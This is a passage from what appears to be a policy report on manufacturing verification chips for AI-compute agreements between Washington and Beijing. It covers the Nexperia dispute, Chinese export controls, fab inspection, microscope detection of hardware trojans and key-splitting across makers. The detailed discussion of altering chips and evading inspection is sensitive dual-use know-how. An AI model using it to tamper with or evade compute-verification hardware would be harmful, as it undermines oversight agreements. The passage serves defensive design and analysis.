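The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no Dutch government had used before. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that he wanted to keep Nexperia's production and know-how available to Europe in an emergency. He told the Dutch parliament that no other country had applied pressure. In a separate case started by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

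On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors from exporting. Carmakers around the world began "scrambling to secure supplies and alternatives", according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico, and the German suppliers Bosch and ZF cut working hours at some plants. Other companies make similar components, but a carmaker has to test a new part before using it, which can take months. In late October Nexperia's Dutch head office worsened the shortage by stopping wafer deliveries to the Dongguan plant after managers there refused its instructions.

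Beijing eased the ban after Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. On 19 November Karremans suspended the Dutch order, seven weeks after issuing it. The court's measures stayed in force, and both Wingtech and the Chinese government demanded their reversal (Saha 2025, *Wingtech demands reinstated control of Nexperia*).

Nexperia has in practice split in two. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation and found that the split had severely disrupted production (Just Auto, *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*). The Chinese side found other wafer suppliers and began mass production on 300 mm wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff, its top executive told the state-run China Daily (Zhang 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The dispute has hurt Wingtech, whose revenue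 fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

Each side is also suing the other. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan and control of Nexperia, and in August a court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets at its request. Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and others, which it accuses of setting up a competing supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that court-appointed officials will look for outside investors. Wingtech says the officials want to leave it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, but they deny seeking to divide the company. Nexperia's interim chief executive,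 Stefan Tilger, thinks the company could still reunite with its Chinese operations, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

### What each side may have learned

The Dutch government could block decisions at Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen, but it could not make the plant in Dongguan ship parts. European governments probably learned that making wafers in Hamburg does little for security of supply if most of them go to China for packaging. A verification programme can avoid this problem by packaging its chips in Europe. Moving packaging after a dispute has begun is slow, and Nexperia was still adding capacity elsewhere more than a year after the export ban.

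Beijing saw a European government act against a Chinese owner after an American warning. Karremans's denial may be accurate, since the court papers also describe serious mismanagement, but Chinese officials have little reason to believe it. They also saw that an export ban could get a minister to compromise within weeks, though it did not sway the court. Xinhua's *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute* (2026) records that in July the two governments agreed to help the companies settle through consultation, yet four months later the court imposed new measures on Wingtech. A European government could promise Beijing a steady supply of verification chips in good faith, and a court could still interrupt it.

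A second ban may also be less effective, because Nexperia's customers now have more alternatives outside China and European carmakers have a strong reason to keep larger stocks.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium and more than half of its germanium. Since August 2023, exporters of either metal from China have needed a licence from the commerce ministry and have had to state who will use it and for what. In December 2024 Beijing banned sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it required licences to export seven rare earths, including yttrium and dysprosium. In October 2025 it announced much broader rules covering five more rare earths and some foreign goods made with Chinese material. They also called for case-by-case review of exports of rare earths used to make chips at 14 nm and below.

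Under the trade truce of November 2025, Beijing suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the ban on sales to the United States until 27 November. It kept the ordinary licence requirements from 2023 and April 2025, which affect European fabs most. In September 2026 Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the extension applies to both suspensions, the October rules will stay on hold until about 10 January 2027 and the ban until late January. In September the White House was still pressing China to restore rare earth shipments.

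A verification chip contains very little of these materials. GlobalFoundries' 22FDX process uses some germanium in its transistors. ST's phase-change memory is usually an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium, and China requires export licences for all three. A 50 nm layer of this alloy across a whole 300 mm wafer would weigh about 0.02 grams. Making enough verification chips for the world's frontier AI chips would take 3,700 wafers, which would need less than 80 grams of the alloy. Even if the process wasted nine tenths of the material, the total would be under a kilogram, which a fab could easily store.

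The machines are harder to protect, because many etching machines have parts coated with yttrium compounds, which wear out, and motors throughout a fab contain rare-earth magnets. A long embargo on these materials could eventually slow production for every customer, including production of the verification chips. But that would take months, and the fab could probably finish a small order first.

The licensing process also gives Beijing information. In 2025 European companies complained that Chinese officials were asking for sensitive details about their products and customers before approving rare-earth exports. A fab that made verification chips should therefore keep its licence applications general, or buy its yttrium through a supplier that knows nothing about the programme.

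### Chinese-owned fabs in Europe

LFoundry, in Avezzano in central Italy, is the nearest Chinese-owned equivalent to GlobalFoundries Dresden. It makes chips for other companies on 200 mm wafers at about 110 to 150 nm, so in principle it could make the same slow signing chip as X-FAB. The Chinese foundry SMIC bought 70% of LFoundry in 2016 and sold the stake in 2019 to a buyer from Jiangsu province. LFoundry's parent is now Wuxi Xichan Microchip, which is backed by state investors in the city of Wuxi, and no later change of ownership is publicly known.

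Washington would object to LFoundry for much the same reasons Beijing would object to GlobalFoundries. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the managers of LFoundry's parent company live within reach of the Chinese authorities. The parent company could also send engineers to LFoundry's plant in Avezzano, where they could alter the manufacturing process.

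Chinese ownership of a European foundry might not reassure Beijing much. A Dutch court took control of Nexperia away from its Chinese owner, Wingtech, within days, and Italy also has strong powers to restrict foreign shareholders. In 2023 the Italian government limited the Chinese state company Sinochem's influence over the tyre maker Pirelli, although Sinochem was the largest shareholder. An Italian government under American pressure could do something similar at LFoundry.

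Other European governments have made it difficult for Chinese companies to own chip factories. In November 2022, Britain ordered Nexperia to sell a fab in Newport, Wales, which an American company later bought. The same month, Germany stopped the Chinese-owned Swedish firm Silex from buying a fab in Dortmund. These decisions leave Beijing with very few European fabs it could propose as its own choice.

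### China's rules on cryptography

A verification chip from any country would have to meet China's cryptography rules before a Chinese government data centre could use it. China regulates cryptography that does not protect state secrets as "commercial cryptography", under a law that took effect in 2020 and more detailed regulations that followed in 2023. Certification is voluntary for most products but compulsory for some that affect national security or the public interest. Operators of critical infrastructure may use only products that have passed testing and certification. A large government data centre could easily count as critical infrastructure.

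Before a security chip is certified in China, a Chinese laboratory tests it against a national standard with three security levels. The certification body then inspects the factory and carries out further checks after issuing the certificate. A European fab would therefore have to admit Chinese inspectors even to get an ordinary certificate. The chip would also have to use the Chinese algorithms that Fraunhofer's chip lacks: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. China enforced a similar preference in ordinary computers, whose makers for years replaced the international security chip with a Chinese one.

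The Chinese algorithms are public, and international standards include them, so American cryptographers can examine them. But US government rules require American-approved algorithms in federal systems. The simplest compromise would be for each chip to sign every report with both SM2 and an American-approved algorithm. A forger would then have to break both algorithms, though someone who stole the chip's keys could still forge both signatures.

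Signing twice would take almost no extra computation on a chip that reports once a second. A network tap that had to compute both SM3 and SHA-256 hashes for a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would need about 400 simple circuits instead of 200, because the two algorithms process data at about the same rate. The parties could avoid the extra circuits by agreeing on one hash for the traffic and keeping the national algorithms for the signatures.

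China also requires import licences for certain cryptographic goods. The list it published in 2020 covers encrypted telephones and fax machines, cipher machines and some equipment for private networks. A simple signing chip probably falls outside it, but a guarantee processor that encrypts all of an AI chip's traffic might count as a cipher machine. Beijing could exempt any chip it wanted, or delay its licence for years without openly refusing it.

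Washington could worry more about another Chinese rule, which since September 2021 has required companies that supply network products in China to report newly discovered security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. If the rule applied to verification chips, the ministry might learn of a flaw before the US government did. A verification agreement could remove this advantage by requiring the manufacturer to tell both governments at the same time.

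### Would the leverage reassure Beijing or worry Washington?

China's leverage over European chipmakers could give Beijing some assurance that they would keep delivering verification chips. If a company stopped, China could retaliate against its sales in the Chinese market, which is worth more than €4 billion a year to Infineon alone. The company could lose far more than the chip order itself, which at a generous guess of €50 million would be only about 1% of Infineon's sales in China.

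But American pressure has usually prevailed when companies faced both. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's machine sales in 2024, yet ASML complied with every round of restrictions. TSMC also complied when it gave up Huawei as a customer. Losing American machines, parts and software may force a company to close, while losing Chinese sales may only force it to shrink. Chinese leverage works better against a European government acting for its own reasons. The Dutch compromise over Nexperia is the best evidence for this, although it came only after Washington and Beijing had reached their own agreement.

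Washington would worry that Beijing could use the same sales as leverage to have the chips altered. Such a demand would be hard to keep secret, because the company's managers would have to involve engineers who knew the process, and any of them might report it to the German or French authorities. The managers would risk prison, and the company could lose its American business. A Chinese intelligence service that wanted to alter a chip would probably do better to recruit one engineer than to threaten the company.

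China could more easily obtain a chipmaker's silence about a security breach. If a fab's engineers noticed that a few wafers were missing, or that a Chinese inspector had copied files, the managers might deal with it quietly rather than risk their largest market, even without a request from Beijing. In December 2021 Intel apologised to Chinese customers after a public outcry over a letter telling its suppliers to avoid the Xinjiang region. Infineon and ST depend on China enough to feel similar pressure. This is a good reason for the inspectors to report directly to both governments rather than through the company.

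The host government might also keep quiet about Chinese cheating, even if the fab sold nothing in China, because China could retaliate against other companies. In 2021, during a dispute over Taiwan's office in Lithuania, Beijing reportedly pressed the German car supplier Continental to stop using parts made there. German carmakers sell millions of cars in China, and during the Nexperia dispute the strongest pressure on European governments came from the car industry. If Berlin learned that China was cheating at a fab in Dresden, it would have to consider the risk to Volkswagen's factories in China as well as to the fab. Washington would worry that the government might keep quiet about cheating at any site in Germany, and to a lesser extent in France.

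Of the fabs, IHP is the least exposed. It has no large commercial business in China, and making the chip without silicon-germanium transistors would avoid IHP's most obvious need for a material whose export China controls. X-FAB comes next because it has no fab in China and reaches much of the Chinese market only through its customers. ESMC's exposure is harder to judge. TSMC earns a fairly small share of its revenue in China, but it has a fab there, and ESMC's three European shareholders all sell heavily to Chinese carmakers. GlobalFoundries has significant business in China but no fab there. Infineon, NXP and ST are the most exposed, which matters most for ST because its Crolles fab is the strongest candidate of the three.

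## Can inspection, or chips from several fabs, replace trust in one fab?

Washington or Beijing could pressure any European fab that might make verification chips, through its owner, suppliers or customers. The two governments might therefore do better not to rely on the fab's honesty. They could watch production and examine the finished chips closely enough to detect tampering. They could also build each device from chips made in several countries, so that no single fab could compromise it.

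### Watching production

Aarne and Petrie propose several safeguards for the finished chips, in addition to locked machines, cameras, staff vetting, resident observers and independent testing. The chips would travel between sites in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it. Inspectors would take perhaps one finished device in a thousand for much harder tests. They would feed these devices malformed inputs to provoke unexpected behaviour, try to break into them to see whether they wiped their keys, and photograph some of the chips under a microscope. Each customer would receive a random selection of the remaining devices, so nobody could buy up a bad batch.

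Aarne and Petrie propose publishing all these procedures, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know them anyway. They also propose asking intelligence agencies to try to get an altered chip past the checks, and rewarding those that succeed. An attacker would have to defeat several largely independent checks, so Aarne and Petrie expect that even an imperfect version would leave production harder to attack than other parts of the system. That is plausible, but it assumes the fab would let inspectors do all this.

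No foundry appears to have said publicly which steps it would accept, so the following is inference. Much of the scheme takes place after the wafers leave the fab and would hardly affect the foundry's other customers. Independent tests would reveal the foundry's yield, the share of chips that work. It might object to this, but yield on a mature process is a minor secret.

Observers in the fab would be harder to accept, though making the chips in a separate batch would help. In a 300 mm fab, wafers travel between machines in closed carriers that hold up to 25 wafers each, so an order of 3,700 wafers would fill 148 carriers. Observers could follow these carriers from a control room and read only the machine records for them. Where the records contain confidential recipes, the fab could show a hash of each recipe instead. If the hash stayed the same from one carrier to the next, the recipe had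 not changed, so observers could detect a change partway through the run. They could not detect tampering already in the recipe at the start, and they would have to trust the computer that calculated the hashes.

A busy foundry would probably refuse to have its printing machines locked, because they switch between customers' masks many times a day. The two governments could delay orders from carmakers and defence companies if all the foundry's other designs needed their approval. The foundry might instead agree to lock the verification chip's masks in a cabinet that opens only with keys from both governments.

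GlobalFoundries would also be unlikely to let Chinese officials investigate its staff. German authorities could vet them, but then Washington and Beijing would have to trust the German authorities. IHP could accept more of the scheme than the others, because it has few commercial customers and could perhaps reserve its pilot line for the two or three months a small batch takes. Inspectors at any of these fabs might need an export licence to take home some of what they learned.

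### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Suppose inspectors examine a random share p of all the chips, and someone has altered n of them. Each altered chip escapes selection with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors examine one chip in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered chips. For 3,000 altered chips the chance rises to 95%, and for 100 it falls below 10%. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie give the formula behind these figures and the same 63%, but they mistakenly describe the formula as the chance that no altered chip is picked.

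The number of chips an attacker needs to alter depends on the attacker's goal. Aarne and Petrie point out that hiding a large training run would take many compromised devices, while stealing a powerful model might take only one. Inspectors who sampled one chip in a thousand would miss a single altered guarantee processor 99.9% of the time.

Random allocation gives better protection here, because the attacker cannot choose where the altered chips end up. If 1,000 altered chips were mixed with 20.2 million others, a data centre that received 10,000 chips would have a 39% chance of getting at least one altered chip. Random allocation works only if both countries draw their chips from the same pool.

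Someone inside a fab would also find it hard to alter just one chip. A modern printing machine exposes a rectangle of up to 26 by 33 mm at a time, which holds about 80 chips of 10 mm². If an insider used a false mask for one exposure, a sample of one chip in every thousand would have about an 8% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the insider swapped a whole wafer, with about 5,490 working chips, the chance would be 99.6%.

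Inspectors could improve on this by taking one chip from every wafer. This would require 3,700 chips instead of 20,200 and guarantee a sample from any wafer that had been swapped whole. But it would catch a single false exposure only about 1% of the time.

A change in the genuine mask is printed on every wafer. But the mask carries about 80 copies of the chip, and an attacker might alter just one of them. Inspectors could examine 80 chips, one from each position on the mask. Their sample would then include the altered chip, and detection would depend on whether the change shows up in the images.

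### What microscopes can find

The best public evidence on this comes from a 2023 German experiment. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four real chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, with their layout files. Moos had designed the chips earlier and could not alter them after manufacture. Moos therefore altered the layout files, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, so that each chip differed from its file in ten places. The rest of the team then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

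The changes concerned standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine to build a chip's logic. In each chip, four cells contained logic where the layout file showed only filler, and six contained a different kind of logic from what the file showed. The team looking for the changes milled each chip open from the back, dissolved the silicon and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then lined up the images with the layout and compared them cell by cell.

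| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Area photographed | 2.1 mm² | 1.8 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 1.0 mm² |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

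The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells and raised 517 false alarms, few enough for people to check by hand. Dirt caused some of the problems, since a single speck of dust could hide a row of cells on the 28 nm chip. Ruhr University Bochum expects better results from a clean room and from microscopes built for photographing chips.

These results are encouraging, but ten changes per chip is a small test. Even 30 out of 30 on the three older chips is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Moos also placed the changes at random, while a real attacker would choose the changes that are hardest to see. The team photographed only the lowest layer, so the experiment did not test how well inspectors can find changes in the wiring above it.

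In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images by comparing the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. They averaged many examples of each cell type to remove noise. They found all 40 changes, including the three that the first team had missed, and had fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one, where bright spots in the images interfered with the analysis.

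The new analysis also showed that poor images were only part of the problem at 28 nm. That chip's cell library, the set of standard cells available to its designers, has many more cells that look alike but do different things. Better microscopes cannot distinguish cells that look the same in this kind of image, and examining more chips doesn't help either, because the change is equally hard to see in every one. Some alterations are designed to be invisible to nearly all imaging, so an inspection that finds nothing can never prove that a chip is sound.

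Designers can avoid most look-alike cells with almost no increase in a chip's area or power use. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine troublesome cell types from a 28 nm processor design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still swap in one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell that belonged there. The parties to an agreement should exclude such cells from a verification chip's design, whichever fab makes it.

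### From the test chips to Dresden and IHP

The 28 nm chip is the closest guide to GlobalFoundries' 22 nm FD-SOI process in Dresden, and it suggests that inspection there would be possible but demanding. The 22 nm cells are probably at least as hard to tell apart as those on the 28 nm chip. The insulating layer under FD-SOI transistors might help by giving inspectors an even surface to stop at when they strip away the silicon, but neither study tested this. The Fraunhofer institutes are now examining their own 22 nm security chip with infrared light and a specially developed electron-microscope scan. According to Fraunhofer IIS, these methods make even the chip's smallest structures clearly visible. The institutes could follow Moos's example and change the layout file in undisclosed places, then ask American and Chinese laboratories to find the differences.

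Inspection is limited more by imaging time than by what microscopes can see. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, one microscope would take about 16 days to photograph the lowest layer of a 10 mm² chip. Ten microscopes could examine 80 chips, one from each mask position, in about four months. Examining one chip from each of 3,700 wafers would take them nearly 16 years.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to speed this up. Inspectors could strip separate copies of a chip down to different layers and scan them all at once, use multi-beam microscopes, or scan only the security-critical part. If that part covered 1 mm², the ten microscopes could check one chip per wafer in about 19 months. But an attacker who knew the plan would put the change elsewhere on the chip, so inspectors would also need to scan other randomly chosen areas.

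Inspection should be easier at 130 nm. The first team found every change at 90 nm, and IHP's features are larger. The HEP security chip has about half as many gates as the 90 nm test chip had cells. Scanning the HEP chip's lowest layer at the speed of the 90 nm experiment would take about nine days, and probably less, because coarser images would be enough. IHP's open design kit would also let both governments check for look-alike cells before the first wafer is made. For the Dresden process, they would need GlobalFoundries' permission or a finished chip to take apart. Dorschel and colleagues found some look-alike cells in all four libraries, so IHP's probably has a few too.

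### Checking the chips that are actually installed

Examining a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so inspectors can only infer that the installed chips are the same. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a method that leaves the chip intact. Silicon is nearly transparent to infrared light at a wavelength of about 1,050 nm, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the chip, even after the chip is soldered to a board.

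The infrared images are much coarser. Each pixel in one of Huang's images covers about 1.7 micrometres, roughly twice the height of a 28 nm logic gate, so the method can identify memory blocks and other large structures but cannot detect a change to a single cell. Huang therefore proposes combining it with self-tests that a malicious circuit could pass only if it contained enough extra logic to show up in infrared.

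Huang has since worked on a mostly open 22 nm security chip, made by TSMC, that suits this kind of inspection, according to bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*. Infrared images of such a chip can rule out hidden memory blocks, bunniestudios explains. Halfacree reports in *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips* that a robot can now take the pictures in minutes. At five minutes a chip, one robot could check 10,000 chips in about five weeks, so inspectors could examine every chip for a data centre instead of a sample.

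The method works only on chips with a bare back. That suits Huang's aim of letting people check devices that hold their own secrets. But the state that hosts a verification chip may want to defeat its security, and a bare back exposes the chip to laser attacks. The parties could scan each chip just before sealing it into its enclosure, but they would then have to rely on the seal.

### Splitting the key among several makers

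Even very thorough inspection can miss a bad chip. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) assume that some chips are bad and that nobody can tell which. They divide a private key among chips from different makers, so that the key stays safe as long as at least one of the chips is good.

With three chips, each one chooses its own secret number xᵢ and multiplies it by G, a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The result, Yᵢ, can be made public, because nobody knows a practical way to work back from it to xᵢ. The device's public key is the sum

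Y = Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃

The matching private key would be x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but no chip ever holds that sum. Each chip must send the others a hash of its Yᵢ before revealing the value itself. Otherwise a malicious chip could wait for the other two values and choose its own to cancel them out. It would then hold the private key for the combined public key.

To sign a report, each chip picks a fresh random number rᵢ and publishes rᵢ·G. The three points add up to R. The chips then compute e, a hash of R and the report, and each returns

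sᵢ = rᵢ − e·xᵢ

An ordinary computer adds the three answers to get s, and anyone can check the signature by confirming that s·G + e·Y = R. This computer need not be trustworthy, because it never receives a secret number. An attacker needs all three secrets to forge a signature, and a chip with a bad random number generator exposes only its own share. Mavroudis and colleagues note that malfunctioning generators in smart cards allowed researchers to break 184 keys from Taiwanese citizens' digital certificates.

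Mavroudis and colleagues built a prototype with 120 smart-card chips on one circuit board, in 40 groups of three from different manufacturers. A signature took about 517 milliseconds whether one chip signed or ten, because the chips work at the same time. Preparing the random points took another 169 milliseconds, but the device can do this in advance. Creating a key, which happens only once, took about 0.3 seconds longer with three chips than with one. All 40 groups together produced 77 signatures a second, so a single group would be fast enough to sign a power reading every second, or a regular summary from a network tap.

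A verification programme's main cost would be in manufacturing. Using three fabs would require a separate layout, set of masks and inspection for each, though the inspections could be less thorough. Each fab's order would still be small, at about 460 wafers if one set of verification chips served eight AI chips.

Mavroudis and colleagues calculate that if each of k makers independently has probability q of producing a bad chip, at least one of the k chips is good with probability 1 − qᵏ. With three makers and q at 10%, that is 99.9%. The formula does not hold if the failures are linked. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how serious an attack becomes when parties at different stages of production work together. Three chips that ran the same faulty software would also fail together, as they would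 have if all had used the Infineon library that leaked secrets through its timing. Each maker should therefore have its own team write the software.

### One chip from Dresden, one from America and one from China

A device could contain one chip from GlobalFoundries Dresden, one from a fab in the United States and one from a fab in China, and require all three to sign every report. If the device is in a Chinese data centre, Washington assumes that Beijing has copied the secret in the Chinese chip and perhaps has an agent in Dresden. Beijing still cannot forge a report without the secret in the American chip, which an American fab made under American supervision. In an American data centre, the Chinese chip protects Beijing in the same way. Each government has to trust only the chip from its own country, so it does not matter who owns the Dresden fab.

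The Dresden chip adds little to this arrangement beyond a backup in case Chinese engineers extract the secret from the American chip, which they would possess for years.

An even simpler method for signatures alone would be to give each chip its own key and have both governments reject any report missing one of the signatures. The reports would be longer, but the Chinese chip could use China's SM2 algorithm and the American chip an American one. Splitting a single key is more useful for decryption, where no chip should be able to read the message alone.

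Neither method stops one party from halting the system, because any chip can block a report by failing to sign it. Washington could hide a switch in the American chip that blocked a Chinese data centre's reports, then accuse Beijing of concealing something. Beijing could make the Chinese chip fail whenever it had something to conceal. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this weakness in their prototype, arguing that a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks undetected. That may not be enough between rivals, because inspectors could see which chip had stopped signing but not always whether its maker or its host was responsible.

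A threshold scheme, in which any k of t chips can sign, would keep the reports coming. The key stays secret if up to k − 1 chips leak, and the device keeps working if up to t − k chips stop:

| | All three must sign | Any two of three | Any three of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking chips the key survives | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Stopped chips the device survives | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What Washington needs for a forgery, besides its own chip's secret | Dresden's and China's | Dresden's or China's | Any two of the other three |

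If any two of the three chips are enough to validate a report, the Dresden chip decides whenever the American and Chinese chips disagree. If the American government could obtain the Dresden chip's secret through GlobalFoundries, it could forge reports without China's chip, so Beijing's objections to the company's American parent would matter as much as before. An agent in Dresden could also obtain the secret for Beijing, which could then forge reports without the American chip.

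The four-chip version avoids this but needs one more supplier, which might be IHP or X-FAB. Either government could then switch off its own chip without stopping the reports. To forge a report, it would have to compromise both European makers, or one of them and its rival's chip. This reduces how much trust any one European fab needs, but it requires two European fabs that no single government could easily influence together.

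### What a split key leaves unprotected

If one sensor feeds all the chips, whoever controls it can make them sign a false reading, even if every chip works correctly. To prevent this, each chip would need its own sensor, or at least its own connection to the thing it measures, and would have to withhold its signature when the reported value did not match its own measurement. In a threshold scheme, which requires signatures from only some of the chips, enough chips would have to do this that the rest could not reach the threshold.

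A network tap or guarantee processor handles the data itself, so dividing the signing key does not protect the traffic. For these devices, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two complete processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc. All the traffic would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor could then send something out only if the other produced exactly the same output. Aarne and Petrie guess this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, which they consider bearable.

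Two processors make halting easier, because a single deliberate mismatch would shut down the AI chip as well as the reports. With only two, there is also no majority to show which one was wrong. Both processors would see the data, and one might leak it by radio or through small changes in its power use. The device would still need a shielded enclosure that both sides trusted, to protect the processors and the circuit that compares their outputs. Aarne and Petrie propose putting one enclosure inside another, with each bloc making one.
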